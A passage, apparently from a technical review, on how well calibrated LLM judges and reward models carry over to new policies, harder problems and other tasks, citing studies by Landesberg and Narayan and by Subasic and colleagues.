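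Better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy. A simpler judge built on the same language model had an average calibration error of 14 points, twice that of the better-calibrated reward. The policy trained with the simpler judge reached 75.5 percent. The 1.3-point difference between this policy and the one trained with the better-calibrated reward was within the margin of error.

The correction worked less well on harder problems and other subjects. On problems that the starting model mostly failed, the reward model predicted that 28 percent of answers were correct, but only 17 percent were. On programming tasks, only 74 percent of answers with a predicted probability above 90 percent were correct. Refitting the correction with 100 labelled programming answers reduced the average error there from 14 to 9 points.

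Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose checking the correction on every new policy. They fitted a cheap judge's scores to GPT-5's ratings of answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, then tested whether the corrected scores matched GPT-5's ratings on average for other policies. The correction passed for a rerun of the same model, a larger Llama model and a version with a different system prompt. It failed for a policy designed to be unhelpful, whose answers it overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because GPT-5 supplied the ratings, the test doesn't show whether a correction based on human ratings would carry over equally well.

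Calibrating on a different mix of answers can also cause errors. In another of their experiments, one answer won 51 percent of the test comparisons, but the estimated win rate was wrong by about 14 percentage points when that answer won 30 or 70 percent of the comparisons used for calibration. Landesberg and Narayan recommend labelling 50 to 200 answers from each new policy. They warn that an average error of zero can hide errors that cancel out, such as overrating the worst answers and underrating the best. A developer who wants to measure rare, serious failures would need to check the low scores separately.

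More labels do not always solve the problem. Subasic and colleagues compared 17 methods on BiGGen Bench, where each prompt has its own scoring instructions, and none worked well. They concluded that how uniform the task was mattered more than the method, the judge or the number of labels, and they recommended fitting a separate correction for each kind of task. Separate corrections are more accurate, but a developer can compare the corrected scores across tasks only if the human ratings mean the same thing in all of them.
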